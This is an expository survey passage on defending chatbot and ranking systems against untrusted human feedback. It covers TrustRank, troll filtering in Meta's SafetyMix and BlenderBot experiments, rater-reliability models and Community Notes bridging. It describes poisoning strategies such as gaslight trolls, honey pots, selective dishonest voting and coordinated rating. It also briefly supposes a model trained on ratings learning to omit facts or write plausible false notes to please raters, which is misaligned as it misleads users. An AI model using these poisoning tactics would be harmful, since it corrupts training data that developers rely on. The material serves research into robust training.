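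Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, treat the problem more generally. A share α of the data comes from the source of interest, and the rest can be anything. If half the data is bad, an attacker can supply points that look exactly like the real ones except for a shifted average. No method can then identify the real half. Charikar and his co-authors suspected that such symmetries might be the only serious obstacle. They therefore looked for methods that return a short list of answers, at least one of which is nearly right, an approach called list-decodable learning.

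Returning a list of answers works because bad data that resembles the good data shifts the answer only a little, while bad data that would shift it a lot forms a separate cluster. The list needs to grow only with 1/α, or some power of it, where α is the share of good data. For estimating an average, the error grows roughly as 1/√α, so it doubles when the good share falls from 20 per cent to 5 per cent.

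A few verified points are then enough to pick the right answer from the list. Choosing among m candidates takes on the order of log(m) verified points. For example, if each point rules out half of the remaining candidates, three are enough to choose among eight. So a small trusted sample can make a mostly bad dataset usable, because the larger dataset has already narrowed down the possible answers. This fails if none of the large dataset is good. The designer also needs some idea of α and can't get it from unverified data.

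### Starting points for reputation

The same need for a starting point appears when users judge each other instead of items. In a reputation system, users rate or recommend other users, and a formula turns the whole network of recommendations into scores. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that someone can use fake accounts to exploit any symmetric formula. As Traupman explains, the scores from a symmetric formula stay the same if users swap names but keep their links, so each user's score depends only on their position in the network.

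A symmetric formula is easy to fool because it gives the same score to any two accounts in identical positions in the network. An attacker can copy the entire network with fake accounts, creating a fake for every real member and a fake link for every real link. The copy of the most respected real member then gets the same score as the original, so even an attacker with no reputation can control an account that ties for first place.

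A formula can avoid this problem by measuring reputation outwards from a chosen member or group. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) reports that Cheng and Friedman showed some of these asymmetric formulas resist fake accounts. In one approach, trust flows from the starting member through links of limited capacity. If honest members have given an attacker only three links, and each can carry one vote, at most three fake votes can get through, even if he has 10,000 accounts. The duplicate network from the previous example would get no trust, because no path leads to it from the starting member.

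The starting point can differ from user to user. Paul Christiano's *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2016) describes a protocol that lets honest users deal reliably with each other while limiting the harm from malicious or incompetent ones. Its guarantee covers every group of honest users at once, even groups with incompatible tastes. The protocol would suit a recommendation service, which can give different people different results. It is less useful to a company that trains one model for all its users, because the company still has to choose whose starting point to adopt.

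TrustRank shows what a small start can do on the real web. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, wanted to push down spam sites, by which they meant sites built to mislead search engines. Their method modifies PageRank, which scores a site by the links it receives and counts a link for more if it comes from a high-scoring site. If t is a site's trust, the modified formula is

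t(site) = 0.85 × Σ t(q)/n(q) + 0.15 × d(site)

The sum runs over the sites q that link to this one, and n(q) is the number of sites that q links to. The term d distributes the initial trust. PageRank gives every site an equal share, which makes it symmetric. TrustRank divides all the initial trust among a seed set of trusted sites. Trust then spreads from the seed set along the links and weakens at each step.

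To choose the seed, the team first ranked sites by how much of the web could be reached by following their links. Spam was common at the top of this list, because some spammers had copied a whole web directory. The team took the top 25,000 sites, kept the roughly 7,900 that appeared in a major directory, and examined the first 1,250 of these by hand. Only 178 entered the seed, each controlled by an identifiable body such as a government, university or company. The search engine AltaVista had indexed about 31 million sites at the time.

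To test the result, one of the three researchers classified a sample of 1,000 sites by hand, after watching professional spam-hunters at work. The paper acknowledges that having him judge every site could have biased the results. Of the 748 usable sites, 135 were spam. The researchers sorted all sites into 20 groups by PageRank, and almost 20 per cent of the usable sample in the second-highest group was spam. When they sorted by TrustRank into groups of the same sizes, the top five groups had virtually no spam, and the spam sites from the second-highest PageRank group fell by seven groups on average.

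The method assumes that good sites seldom link to bad ones, but spammers can get such links. They can post them on a respectable message board that nobody moderates. They can also set up what Gyöngyi and colleagues call a honey pot, a site that offers something useful, such as copies of software manuals, but also contains hidden links to spam. Honest people link to the manuals, and the method passes their sites' trust on to the spam. Setting up a honey pot is like answering the gold questions properly, because in both cases the attacker earns trust with good work and then uses it for something else.

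The choice of seed also affects which sites get overlooked. The researchers could not assess 43 sites in their test sample, mostly because these were East Asian and had no English translation. A seed picked by the same people would presumably contain few such sites, so less trust would reach the sites they link to. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so they got no trust unless they were in the seed, however good they were. A search engine could accept this, because PageRank already ranked those sites at the bottom. It would be more serious in a system for learning values, which would ignore people because nobody well connected had linked to them.

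## Scoring users by their record

Developers can verify only a tiny part of what users send a chatbot, but they can keep a record of each user's contributions, compare it with something they already trust, and discount users who often fail the comparison. The clearest experiment on this idea is *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which examines how a chatbot could learn from its "helpers" and ignore its "trolls". The researchers worked at Meta, which was then putting its own chatbot on a public website. Their classifier, with 128 million parameters, is tiny by today's standards, but they planted the trolls themselves, so they knew which labels were wrong and could measure how many the filters caught.

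### An experiment with planted trolls

In their test, called SafetyMix, imaginary users label messages as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns from the labels. The messages came from a pool of 30,000, a tenth of them unsafe, that paid workers had written for an earlier project. Half of the pool was ordinary messages, and the other half was the workers' attempts to write messages that a model would misjudge, such as an insult without swear words. Ju and colleagues gave each imaginary user about ten messages and then corrupted the trolls' labels. A training set had only 200 messages, or about 20 users, because more data would have made the task too easy.

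There were seven types of user:

- Helpers submit ordinary messages and label them correctly.
- Ordinary trolls submit the same kind of message but reverse the label 80 per cent of the time.
- Master trolls also reverse 80 per cent of their labels, but submit the difficult messages.
- Lazy trolls often label at random, so about half of their random labels are right by luck.
- Safe trolls mark everything as safe.
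- Unsafe trolls mark everything as unsafe.
- Gaslight trolls submit only subtle abuse and always mark it as safe.

In each experiment, half the users were helpers and half were trolls of a single type. Ju and colleagues then tested the classifier on 1,000 other messages with correct labels. Only a tenth of these were unsafe, but the unsafe messages as a group counted as much towards the error rate as the safe ones, so a classifier that labelled every message safe would have an error rate of 50 per cent.

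When half the users reverse 80 per cent of their labels, 40 per cent of all labels are wrong. The data still contain the majority of correct labels that a learner needs if it has no outside help. When Ju and colleagues raised the share of wrong labels to 50 per cent, the classifier did no better than guessing. Their filters learn from the same labels, so they would have had no way to tell right labels from wrong ones.

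### Judging the message and judging the user

The simplest filter, per-example removal, evaluates one message at a time. It splits the training data into several parts, trains a model on all but one of them, and uses that model to predict the labels in the remaining part. After doing this for every part, it drops each message whose label differs from the prediction and trains the final classifier on the rest.

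A single disagreement with the model is weak evidence that a user is a troll, because the model may be wrong. Suppose the model is right 70 per cent of the time, which is about what Ju and colleagues got from unfiltered data with ordinary trolls. It will then disagree with 30 per cent of a helper's labels and 62 per cent of a troll's, so a disagreement is only about twice as likely with a troll as with a helper. Seven disagreements in ten messages are about 26 times as likely with a troll, if the model's mistakes are independent, which is why it helps to keep a record of each user.

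Per-user removal counts the disagreements for each user and discards everything from anyone above a threshold. A combined method discards the worst users in this way and then also drops individual messages from the others where label and prediction disagree. The last method makes the user's record count without letting it decide alone. It first gives each message x a trust score

f(x) = yp + (1 − y)(1 − p)

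where y is 1 if the user marked the message unsafe and 0 if they marked it safe, and p is the model's probability that it is unsafe. So f is simply the probability that the model gives to the user's label. The final score mixes this with the user's record:

score(x) = αf(x) + (1 − α)g(other messages by the same user)

Here g is the average of f over the user's other messages, and α sets how much the message itself counts. Suppose a user marks a message as safe and the model gives it a 45 per cent chance of being unsafe, so that f is 0.55. If the user's other messages average 0.30 and α is 0.5, the score is 0.425. If a user whose other messages average 0.85 sent the same message with the same label, it would score 0.70. With a cut-off of 0.5, the filter would drop the first user's message and keep the second's.

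At α = 1, a user's record has no influence and the method works like per-example removal. The paper says this happens at α = 0, which contradicts its own formula. A companion report on Meta's chatbot describes the score as the message's own trust plus α times the sum for the user's other messages. With that formula, the paper's statement would be correct.

The table gives the error rates in per cent that Ju and colleagues measured with each filter.

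| Trolls in the data | No filter | Per-example | Per-user | Combined | Soft score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpers only) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Ordinary | 31 | 19 | 23 | 12 | 15 | 8 |
| Master | 29 | 18 | 23 | 11 | 14 | 5 |
| Lazy | 16 | 8 | 13 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Safe | 21 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 17 | 6 |
| Unsafe | 22 | 21 | 21 | 10 | 21 | 5 |
| Gaslight | 21 | 31 | 38 | 28 | 30 | 5 |

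With ordinary trolls, the combined method removed most of the damage, cutting the error from 31 per cent to 12. Per-example removal cut it to 19 per cent, and a hypothetical filter that removes exactly the right data cut it to 8. Even perfect removal doesn't match the 4 per cent error achieved with helpers-only data, because it leaves fewer messages to learn from.

Discarding whole users worked less well than judging each message separately, because an ordinary troll labels a fifth of their messages correctly, and with only 200 messages the classifier needs those. The combined method caught 83 per cent of the trolls' bad examples, but nearly half of what it removed was sound. This loss might hardly matter on a platform with millions of messages, provided the sound messages it discards are a fair sample of the rest. The figures are averages over ten runs, or five for the soft score, so a difference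 of a point or two means little.

### Trolls with a perfect record

Against gaslight trolls, every filter that keeps a record of users raised the error, from 21 per cent with no filter to between 28 and 38 per cent. Ju and colleagues consider this kind of troll realistic and left the problem for later research.

The main reason is that nobody in the data labels subtle abuse correctly. The helpers submit only ordinary messages, so the model's only examples of subtle abuse come from the trolls, who mark all of it safe. The model then predicts "safe" for other such messages in the part of the data it hasn't trained on, matching the troll's label. After ten of these messages the troll has an excellent record, which the soft score then uses as evidence that the label on each of them is correct.

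A model trained on a lot of abuse marked "safe" will tend to label abuse as safe, so correct labels from helpers look like errors. Per-example removal caught only 12 per cent of the gaslight messages, and 71 per cent of what it removed came from helpers, so the remaining data contained a larger share of troll messages than before.

Subtlety alone doesn't defeat the filters. The combined method coped well with master trolls, who also submit subtle abuse but mix it with harmless messages that look suspicious and label a fifth of everything correctly. Ju and colleagues don't explain one result that doesn't fit this account. By their count, per-user removal caught 63 per cent of the gaslight messages and removed nothing from the helpers, yet it produced the worst error in the experiment.

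A rater who recognises gold questions can pass the check by answering only those honestly, whereas a gaslight troll passes without ever behaving well. The check misses the troll because it has no correct information about the messages in question. More messages from the same users would only improve the troll's record. Some correctly labelled examples of subtle abuse should help, but they would have to come from somebody the developers already trust.

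### BlenderBot 3

Meta wanted these filters for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters that it opened to American adults in August 2022. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe a plan to keep improving the chatbot with its users' conversations and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and they mention Tay as a warning. They would retrain it in large batches, not continuously, which would leave time to remove bad data first with filters based on users' records. They had also noticed that people who sent one abusive message were more likely than others to send another, a pattern such filters depend on.

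Ju and colleagues tested two of their filters on 527 messages from 81 BlenderBot conversations. Three paid workers judged whether each message was a good response, and the majority decided. At various settings, the soft score identified poor messages more accurately than a filter that looked at each message alone. This supports the idea that a user's other messages help, but the test did not measure whether a chatbot trained on the remaining messages would be any better. The poor messages also included more than trolling. In the wider BlenderBot data, workers judged 31 per cent of users' messages to be poor, but only 42 per cent of those were rude or inappropriate. Many of the rest were off topic or made no sense, as one would expect from bored or confused people.

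BlenderBot's users had not labelled their own messages, so this check could not compare labels with predictions. Ju and colleagues instead scored each message with an existing safety classifier, trained to recognise abuse using messages that paid workers had written and labelled and a collection of toxic Wikipedia comments. The standard for judging the users therefore came from other people. The workers who supplied the verdicts also had to pass a test. They first judged five practice conversations, and later met one whose answer the researchers already knew, hidden among the real tasks. The researchers removed all the work of anyone who got it wrong. These verdicts therefore depended on the researchers' own judgement of a handful of conversations, which is a trusted seed, although the paper doesn't describe it as one.

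The following year Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, used the method on a much larger scale. They had 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from BlenderBot's users, and trained a reward model to predict whether people would find a message good. The model was right 80.7 per cent of the time when trained on the raw reactions, and 82.0 per cent after they removed users whose reactions too often disagreed with the model's predictions. It reached 88.8 per cent when trained instead on 22,928 labels from paid workers, and 89.2 per cent with both sources together.

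By these figures, a quarter as many labels from trusted people helped far more than any cleaning of the public's reactions. But the comparison favours the paid workers, because workers of the same kind labelled the test messages. If users and workers want different things from a chatbot, a model trained on users' reactions will score lower for disagreeing with the workers, even when it correctly predicts what users like.

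The same data suggest that a filter should not judge people in one role by their bad behaviour in another. Xu and colleagues classed a conversation as adversarial if an automatic safety check flagged more than 5 per cent of its messages. About a quarter of the 227,637 conversations met this test. Paid workers rated fewer than half of the human messages in them as good. But when users in these conversations gave a message a thumbs-up, the workers agreed that it was good 81 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent in ordinary conversations. When these users complained that a reply was off topic or nonsensical, the workers rejected the complaint slightly less often than in ordinary conversations. Many people who insult a chatbot apparently still rate its answers honestly, so discarding their ratings because of their language would lose useful information.

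Imitating the users worked less well than learning from their ratings. When Xu's team trained a smaller version of BlenderBot to produce the human side of all the conversations, the share of its replies that the reward model classed as good fell from 83 to 79 per cent. The full-size successor, BlenderBot 3x, learned from its own past replies, which the reward model had labelled good or bad. Human judges rated 94.4 per cent of its replies as good, compared with 85.3 per cent for BlenderBot 3. The user filter probably contributed little to this improvement, since most of the reward model's accuracy came from the paid workers' labels.

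### Reliability scores in preference training

Preference data seldom come with an official right choice to check raters against. According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), researchers have found that more than 20 per cent of the choices are noise in many datasets. A common remedy is to give each rater a reliability parameter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes a version in which a number β measures how closely a rater's choices follow the answers' underlying rewards. In the Bradley–Terry model, β multiplies the difference in reward:

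P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

If the difference is 1.10, a rater with β = 1 picks the better answer 75 per cent of the time, one with β = 3 picks it 96 per cent of the time, and one with β = 0 is guessing. A rater with a negative β tends to pick the worse answer.

Other models leave out that last possibility. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025) assume that a rater judges properly with probability q and otherwise tosses a coin. They report that estimating q for each person makes rankings of AI models more robust to careless raters. Two of them worked for a company that sells this kind of evaluation. Because q can't fall below zero, no rater in the model can do worse than a coin toss, and one who lies on purpose can only appear careless. The mirror-image reading of the votes is ruled out only by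 this assumption.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, apply a similar model to the users of a chatbot. A company can't slip gold questions into other people's chats, because users write their own requests. Cai and Li suggest generating the two answers with two different models, A and B, of which A is known to be better. Careful users should then choose A more often than careless ones do. If careful users choose A with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, does so with probability

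1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user chooses A 74 per cent of the time, and a user with an η of 0.25 chooses it 56 per cent of the time. The company can therefore estimate a user's attentiveness from how often they choose A, without reading the answers.

However, it can't estimate μ from the same votes. A user who chooses A 60 per cent of the time may be fully attentive to two models of similar quality (μ = 0.6, η = 1), or may be mostly clicking at random when A is always better (μ = 1, η = 0.2). Both explanations fit the votes equally well. Cai and Li propose having engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons and estimating μ from those, which again relies on a small amount of trusted outside judgement.

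They tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each, using a reward model in place of a careful person's judgement. Removing the least attentive fifth of users before training raised the trained model's win rate against its untrained version from 63 to 67 per cent on one set of prompts and from 67 to 73 per cent on another. With a different mix of users, the gains were six points and one point. When both answers came from the same model, filtering didn't help, because careful and careless users then chose answer A equally often. All the users were simulated and behaved exactly as the method assumes, so these gains are probably close to the best case.

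Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) used real raters in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Their method is close to Dawid and Skene's, with three possible labels: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they are equally good. It drops comparisons that are probably ties and gives more weight in training to those where the reliable raters agree. With five equally reliable raters, for example, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two vote gets 0.51, whereas ordinary training gives both full weight.

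They added this to three standard training methods and tested it on two datasets and two models of seven or eight billion parameters. It improved 32 of 36 benchmark scores, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount. The gains were typically modest. For instance, one model trained with DPO won 46.6 per cent of its comparisons with an older GPT-4, up from 43.7 per cent without the method. The largest improvement, from 6.1 to 26.1 per cent, only reduced the harm done by training, because the same model won 36.9 per cent before any of it.

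It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from knowing whom to trust. On one dataset, leaving out the reliability estimates removed nearly all of the gain, which suggests that they matter. But the other dataset doesn't record who gave each rating, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of ratings as one person. "Rater three" was whoever's rating was listed third. The method still improved most of the scores. They argue that the positions differ systematically and so carry useful information. But much of the benefit may instead come from dropping or discounting comparisons on which people disagree, which a developer could do without tracking individual raters.

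The first dataset had 227 identified raters, most with reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8. A few scored below 0.4, mainly because they had rated too little for the method to estimate their reliability properly. This is a general problem with judging people by their record, since most users of a public chatbot will have a short one. If the checking model is right 70 per cent of the time and the filter discards users when more than half of their labels differ from the model's, it will discard about 5 per cent of perfectly honest users who have labelled ten messages and about 22 per cent of those who have labelled three.

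A long record has a different weakness, because one number has to describe a person's votes on every subject. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that the same procedure can record a firm preference on one question and no real preference on another. A hostile user can also deliberately vary how honestly they vote. Suppose that in Cai and Li's set-up somebody votes carefully in 48 comparisons and dishonestly in the two that concern a claim they want to plant. With μ at 0.74, this lowers the number of times they choose A from about 37 to 36, which is less than the chance variation of about three either way, so they would keep a high attentiveness score. But a user who sincerely preferred the weaker model's style about half the time would get the same low score as someone clicking at random.

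## Telling honest disagreement from bad faith

Filters that score users by their record treat disagreement as evidence against a user. This worked fairly well in the SafetyMix experiment, because the messages had known labels and most of the planted trolls reversed them. But honest people often disagree about whether a joke is abusive or a political post is misleading. On such questions, a filter that trusts users who agree with the rest will discard those with the less common view, and a sincere member of a minority will look much like a troll or someone clicking at random.

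### Who finds what offensive

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 short posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English without any prejudice or swearing, and five just contained swearing. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (correlation −0.57), while those who thought that hate speech does harm rated them as more racist (correlation 0.53).

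The raters' race made less difference. Black participants found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but they didn't differ significantly in how racist they found them. More conservative raters were more likely to call African American English toxic. In a second study, closer to the way developers usually collect labels, 173 people rated 571 posts. Raters with more racist beliefs again tended to give the anti-Black posts lower ratings.

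These raters disagreed because of what they believed, so more ratings from the same people would not resolve the disagreement. A filter that removes dissenters would remove whichever group was in the minority on the panel, whether that was people with racist beliefs or people who notice racism. Sap and colleagues also tested Perspective API, a popular toxicity detector, and found that its scores for anti-Black posts better matched the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs.

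### What quality filters remove

To find out whom such filters remove, researchers need data in which the spammers (people who answer without doing the task properly) are already identified. For *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) considered 22 datasets and found only two they could use. In one, 123 people judged 350 items for harmful language, and earlier checks had marked 19 of the people as spammers. In the other, 207 online workers answered 16 questions about their experience of such work, and 40 were spammers. Fleisig's team scored everyone with three common measures of reliability and removed those with the lowest scores.

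The filters helped little. In the first dataset, treating everybody as honest was right for 85 per cent of people. Two of the three filters improved on this, but they did best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2 to 4 per cent. In the second dataset, no filter did better than removing nobody. Once the filters removed more than about 5 per cent of the raters, the average answer began to move away from the true average among honest raters, because many of the people removed were honest dissenters.

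The filters failed partly because they work best against people who answer at random. Most real spammers gave answers as varied as those of honest raters, and the ones who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. Suppose 70 per cent of honest raters would call each message safe. Someone who clicks "safe" every time without reading will agree with a randomly chosen honest rater 70 per cent of the time. A careful reader who finds half the messages unsafe may agree only 50 per cent of the time, and so look worse than the spammer.

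Two datasets are a small sample, and the earlier checks may have misjudged some people. Fleisig and colleagues suggest also using evidence such as how long someone spends on the task or how they answer gold questions. This would spare people with unusual opinions, but a hostile rater who recognises the gold questions would still pass.

*NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical model that allows each group of raters to have its own correct answer, so that a minority rater doesn't lose credit for disagreeing with the majority. Standard models can make good minority raters look like poor ones. In simulations, *NUTMEG*'s estimates of raters' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values and were about as good for the minority as for the majority. Its accuracy for the minority fell by about 4 per cent on average when the spam rate rose from zero to a quarter, and some items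 had too few minority raters to distinguish disagreement from spam. Coordinated trolls could also pass for a sincere minority.

### Choosing a jury

A developer who can't detect bad faith in the ratings can still decide openly whose ratings to follow. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a classifier for toxic comments that requires the developer to make that choice. Ordinary classifiers mostly learn the majority's label, so by default they follow the largest group of raters. In the dataset that Gordon's team used, 17,280 people had rated 107,620 comments, and 36 per cent of the time raters disagreed about whether a comment was toxic.

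The developer describes who should sit on a jury, usually of twelve people, such as six women and six men. The system has learned to predict how each person in the dataset would score a new comment on a scale from 0 to 4. It picks people who fit the descriptions and averages their predicted scores, without the jurors ever seeing the comment or talking to each other. It repeats this with other people who fit, typically for 100 juries in all, and takes the median result.

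The system models individuals because members of the same group often disagree. Its predictions of a single person's score were wrong by 0.61 points on average. The error was 0.81 when it used only the person's group memberships, and 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that did not account for who was rating. The ordinary classifier was least accurate for Black raters, with an error of 1.12, compared with 0.65 for the jury system.

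Replacing one juror can change the outcome. Suppose a comment mocks a group whose members would score it 1.4 on average, other people would score it 0.7, and the site removes anything that scores 1 or more. A jury with five members of the group and seven other people averages 0.99, so the comment stays up, but with six of each the average is 1.05 and the comment comes down. The system can search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision, which shows a moderator how much the decision depends on who is on the jury.

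Gordon's team asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to compose juries, and could analyse 16 of them. The share of non-white people on these juries was 2.9 times their share among the original dataset's raters, who were 74 per cent white. The juries reversed about 14 per cent of an ordinary classifier's decisions, especially on comments the original raters had disagreed about.

Jury learning doesn't detect bad faith. If a troll has the traits specified for a jury seat, the system will predict the troll's vote and count it, and Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist model. The findings on racist beliefs also suggest that race and gender are crude guides to how someone will judge a post. But other people can see which kinds of jurors the developer chose and object, and Gordon's team wants organisations to publish the composition of their juries.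 They also worry that a platform might use a jury to avoid blame for its own decisions.

### Agreement between camps

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, doesn't require anyone to choose the jurors. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public if people who usually disagree find it helpful, a method called bridging. Twitter (now X) began the project in 2021 as Birdwatch, and Meta, TikTok and Google now have similar systems.

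Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the formula that predicts how rater u will rate note n:

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. μ is the overall mean, and the rater intercept iᵤ is higher for people who tend to call notes helpful. The rater factor fᵤ and the note factor fₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The note intercept iₙ is the approval that remains after accounting for the raters' leniency and viewpoints.

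The system infers raters' positions from their past ratings, without being told their politics, and in practice the scale mostly corresponds to political orientation. The fitting procedure chooses values that keep prediction errors small, with a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. Because the penalty is larger for intercepts, the procedure attributes approval to shared viewpoints where it can, and only the rest to the note itself. X publishes a note if its intercept is at least 0.40. A note at −0.08 or below counts as not helpful, and one in between needs more ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) still gives the same penalties and thresholds.

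Suppose μ is 0.2, every rater intercept is zero, and the two camps have factors of 0.5 and −0.5. Each of two notes receives 20 ratings, 16 of them helpful. If the raters' positions stay fixed, the best-fitting values are as follows.

| | Helpful ratings, first camp | Helpful ratings, second camp | Total approval | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 80% | 0.91 | 0.28 |
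| Note B | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0 | 0.52 |

X would publish note B but not note A, although a simple vote would have treated them alike. Viewpoint explains nearly all of note A's ratings, since the formula predicts 0.94 for the first camp and 0.03 for the second. Note A got a high total only because more people from the first camp rated it.

But the formula doesn't require a majority in both camps. If ten people from each camp rated a note, and all ten in one camp but only four in the other found it helpful, its intercept would be 0.43, just enough for publication. X also applies other rules, one of which requires at least four helpful ratings from each camp.

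Like the methods that estimate raters' accuracy from their votes, the formula has two mirror-image solutions, because changing the sign of every factor leaves the predictions the same. The ambiguity is harmless here because the note intercepts don't change either, and X never has to decide which camp is right. Instead, it has to assume that a note is good if both camps approve of it.

### How well Community Notes works

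Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the method by surveying Twitter users. In April 2022, people who saw a misleading post with a selected note were about 26 per cent less likely to agree with the post than people who saw it alone. The effect didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. In an earlier survey, notes selected by the bridging method reduced agreement by 41 per cent, while notes selected under the previous rule, which required 84 per cent of ratings to be helpful, reduced it by 22 per cent. The researchers had used that earlier survey to choose their method, so the 41 per cent figure probably overstates the method's effect.

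The surveys are good evidence that notes can change readers' minds, but they didn't test whether the notes were true, so a persuasive false note would have done equally well. X publishes both the ratings and the code, so outsiders can at least check that it follows its own rule. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the procedure and found that 99.7 per cent of the notes got the same status as on X.

The rule leaves most notes unpublished. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that volunteers had written 1.85 million notes by January 2025. Of these, 7.9 per cent had the status "helpful", 4.0 per cent had the status "not helpful", and 88.1 per cent still needed more ratings, even though about 60 per cent of all individual ratings were "helpful". Many of the unpublished notes may be poor, but the figures don't show how many are correct and haven't won support from both camps.

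Notes also need to appear quickly. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which posts got about 50 per cent fewer reposts if a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10 per cent fewer if it took about 48 hours. Requiring more ratings before publication would make mistakes less likely, but more notes would arrive too late to have much effect on reposts.

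Bridging is harder to cheat than a simple vote, since extra votes from one camp add little. But the system infers a rater's camp only from their past ratings, so a coordinated group can appear more diverse than it is. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, simulated this on the core formula without X's other defences. Up to 10.7 per cent of notes with scores below the median could be pushed over the publication threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings each. None of the notes with the very lowest scores were this easy to promote. X has since added a check that compares a note's overall score with its score among people X asked to rate it. X also looks for accounts that rate together suspiciously often.

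### Pressure to agree

Community Notes also filters out raters who disagree too often with the outcome. In the version that Wojcik's team described, the system gave each note a provisional label and ignored any rater whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66 per cent of the time. This test and a similar one for note writers removed about half of all raters. Suppose a sincere rater agrees with the label on every uncontroversial note but on none of the controversial ones. She fails the first test if more than 34 per cent of the notes used to assess her are controversial.

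In September 2022 the project also made the right to write notes depend on how well a person's ratings matched the final results. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared behaviour before and after this change and found that the share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, while the rest of that camp moved closer to the centre. The share of the smaller camp's ratings that went to controversial notes also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

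People seem to have learned to vote for the expected winner, or to avoid notes on which they might lose. To check that newcomers weren't responsible for the shift, Alimohammadi's team followed 1,202 people who were active before and after the new rule. The correlation between their ratings and the match between rater and note factors fell from 0.79 to 0.53. This evidence is observational, and the new rule may not explain the whole shift, because the project also relaxed its definition of a helpful note around that time and Twitter changed owners in October.

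If people do vote this way, bridging loses some of the minority's votes. A note may also seem to have support from both camps because members of one camp are afraid to object. Bridging relies on people continuing to disagree in public, so its results become less informative when a rule punishes disagreement.

Alimohammadi's team proposes to reward predictability instead of agreement. After fitting the formula once, their method calculates σᵤ², the average squared difference between a rater's actual and predicted ratings. It then fits the formula again and gives each rater a weight of

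1/σᵤ²

A person with a variance (σᵤ²) of 0.05 would count four times as much as a person with 0.20, whichever camp they belong to. On past data, this weighting reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7 per cent. A consistent dissenter keeps her influence, which is an improvement on the 66 per cent rule.

But a predictable rater isn't necessarily honest or careful. Someone who always votes for their own side is very predictable. Someone who calls every note helpful may also be fairly predictable, and the spammers Fleisig's team could identify behaved much like this. The method might give either kind of rater more weight than a thoughtful person who sometimes sides with the other camp. Better predictions of people's ratings also don't show that the published notes are better.

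### Training models on the ratings

Community Notes could also supply a different kind of preference data. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) proposes that both people and language models write notes, while human raters decide which to publish. Developers would then use the ratings to train the models to write better notes. Li's team, which includes members of X's Community Notes staff, calls this reinforcement learning from community feedback. They outline a research agenda and acknowledge that the approach brings new risks.

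Notes A and B show how this could differ from training on thumbs-up clicks. A reward based on total approval would be 0.8 for both notes, so a model would not learn to prefer either. A reward based on the note intercept would be 0.28 for note A and 0.52 for note B, so the model would learn to write notes that appeal to both camps rather than flatter one. Models could also write notes faster than volunteers, which might reduce the delay, although human raters would still need time to judge them.

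Such a model would still have an incentive to please its raters. It might learn to check its sources and avoid loaded language, which would be useful, but it might also learn to leave out facts that one camp dislikes or to write false notes that sound reasonable to everyone. Raters who don't open the links could reward any of these habits. The surveys of 2021 and 2022 can't show which habits a model would pick up, because they tested notes that people had written without this kind of training.

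### What two camps can agree on

Bridging stops a sincere bigot's view from being published if it is popular only in his own camp, even if that camp is the larger one. The usual checks for spam and collusion don't catch this case. But bridging also blocks a reformer's view if it is popular only in her camp.

A correct statement can fail for the same reason. Suppose all ten raters in one camp accept an accurate note about a vaccine, but only one of the ten in the other camp does. With the same values as before, the note's intercept is 0.30 and it stays unpublished. On X, a misleading post then goes uncorrected, but readers can still look elsewhere. A chatbot has to say something when a user asks whether the vaccine is safe, and if its developers trained it only on answers that both camps accept, its answer might be vague.

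The camps can also share a prejudice. In 1950s Britain, Labour and Conservative voters disagreed about nationalising industry, but most people in both parties would probably have agreed that homosexual acts should remain a crime. A bridging system rewards statements that both camps find acceptable, whether or not they are decent, so it would have counted this one as common ground.

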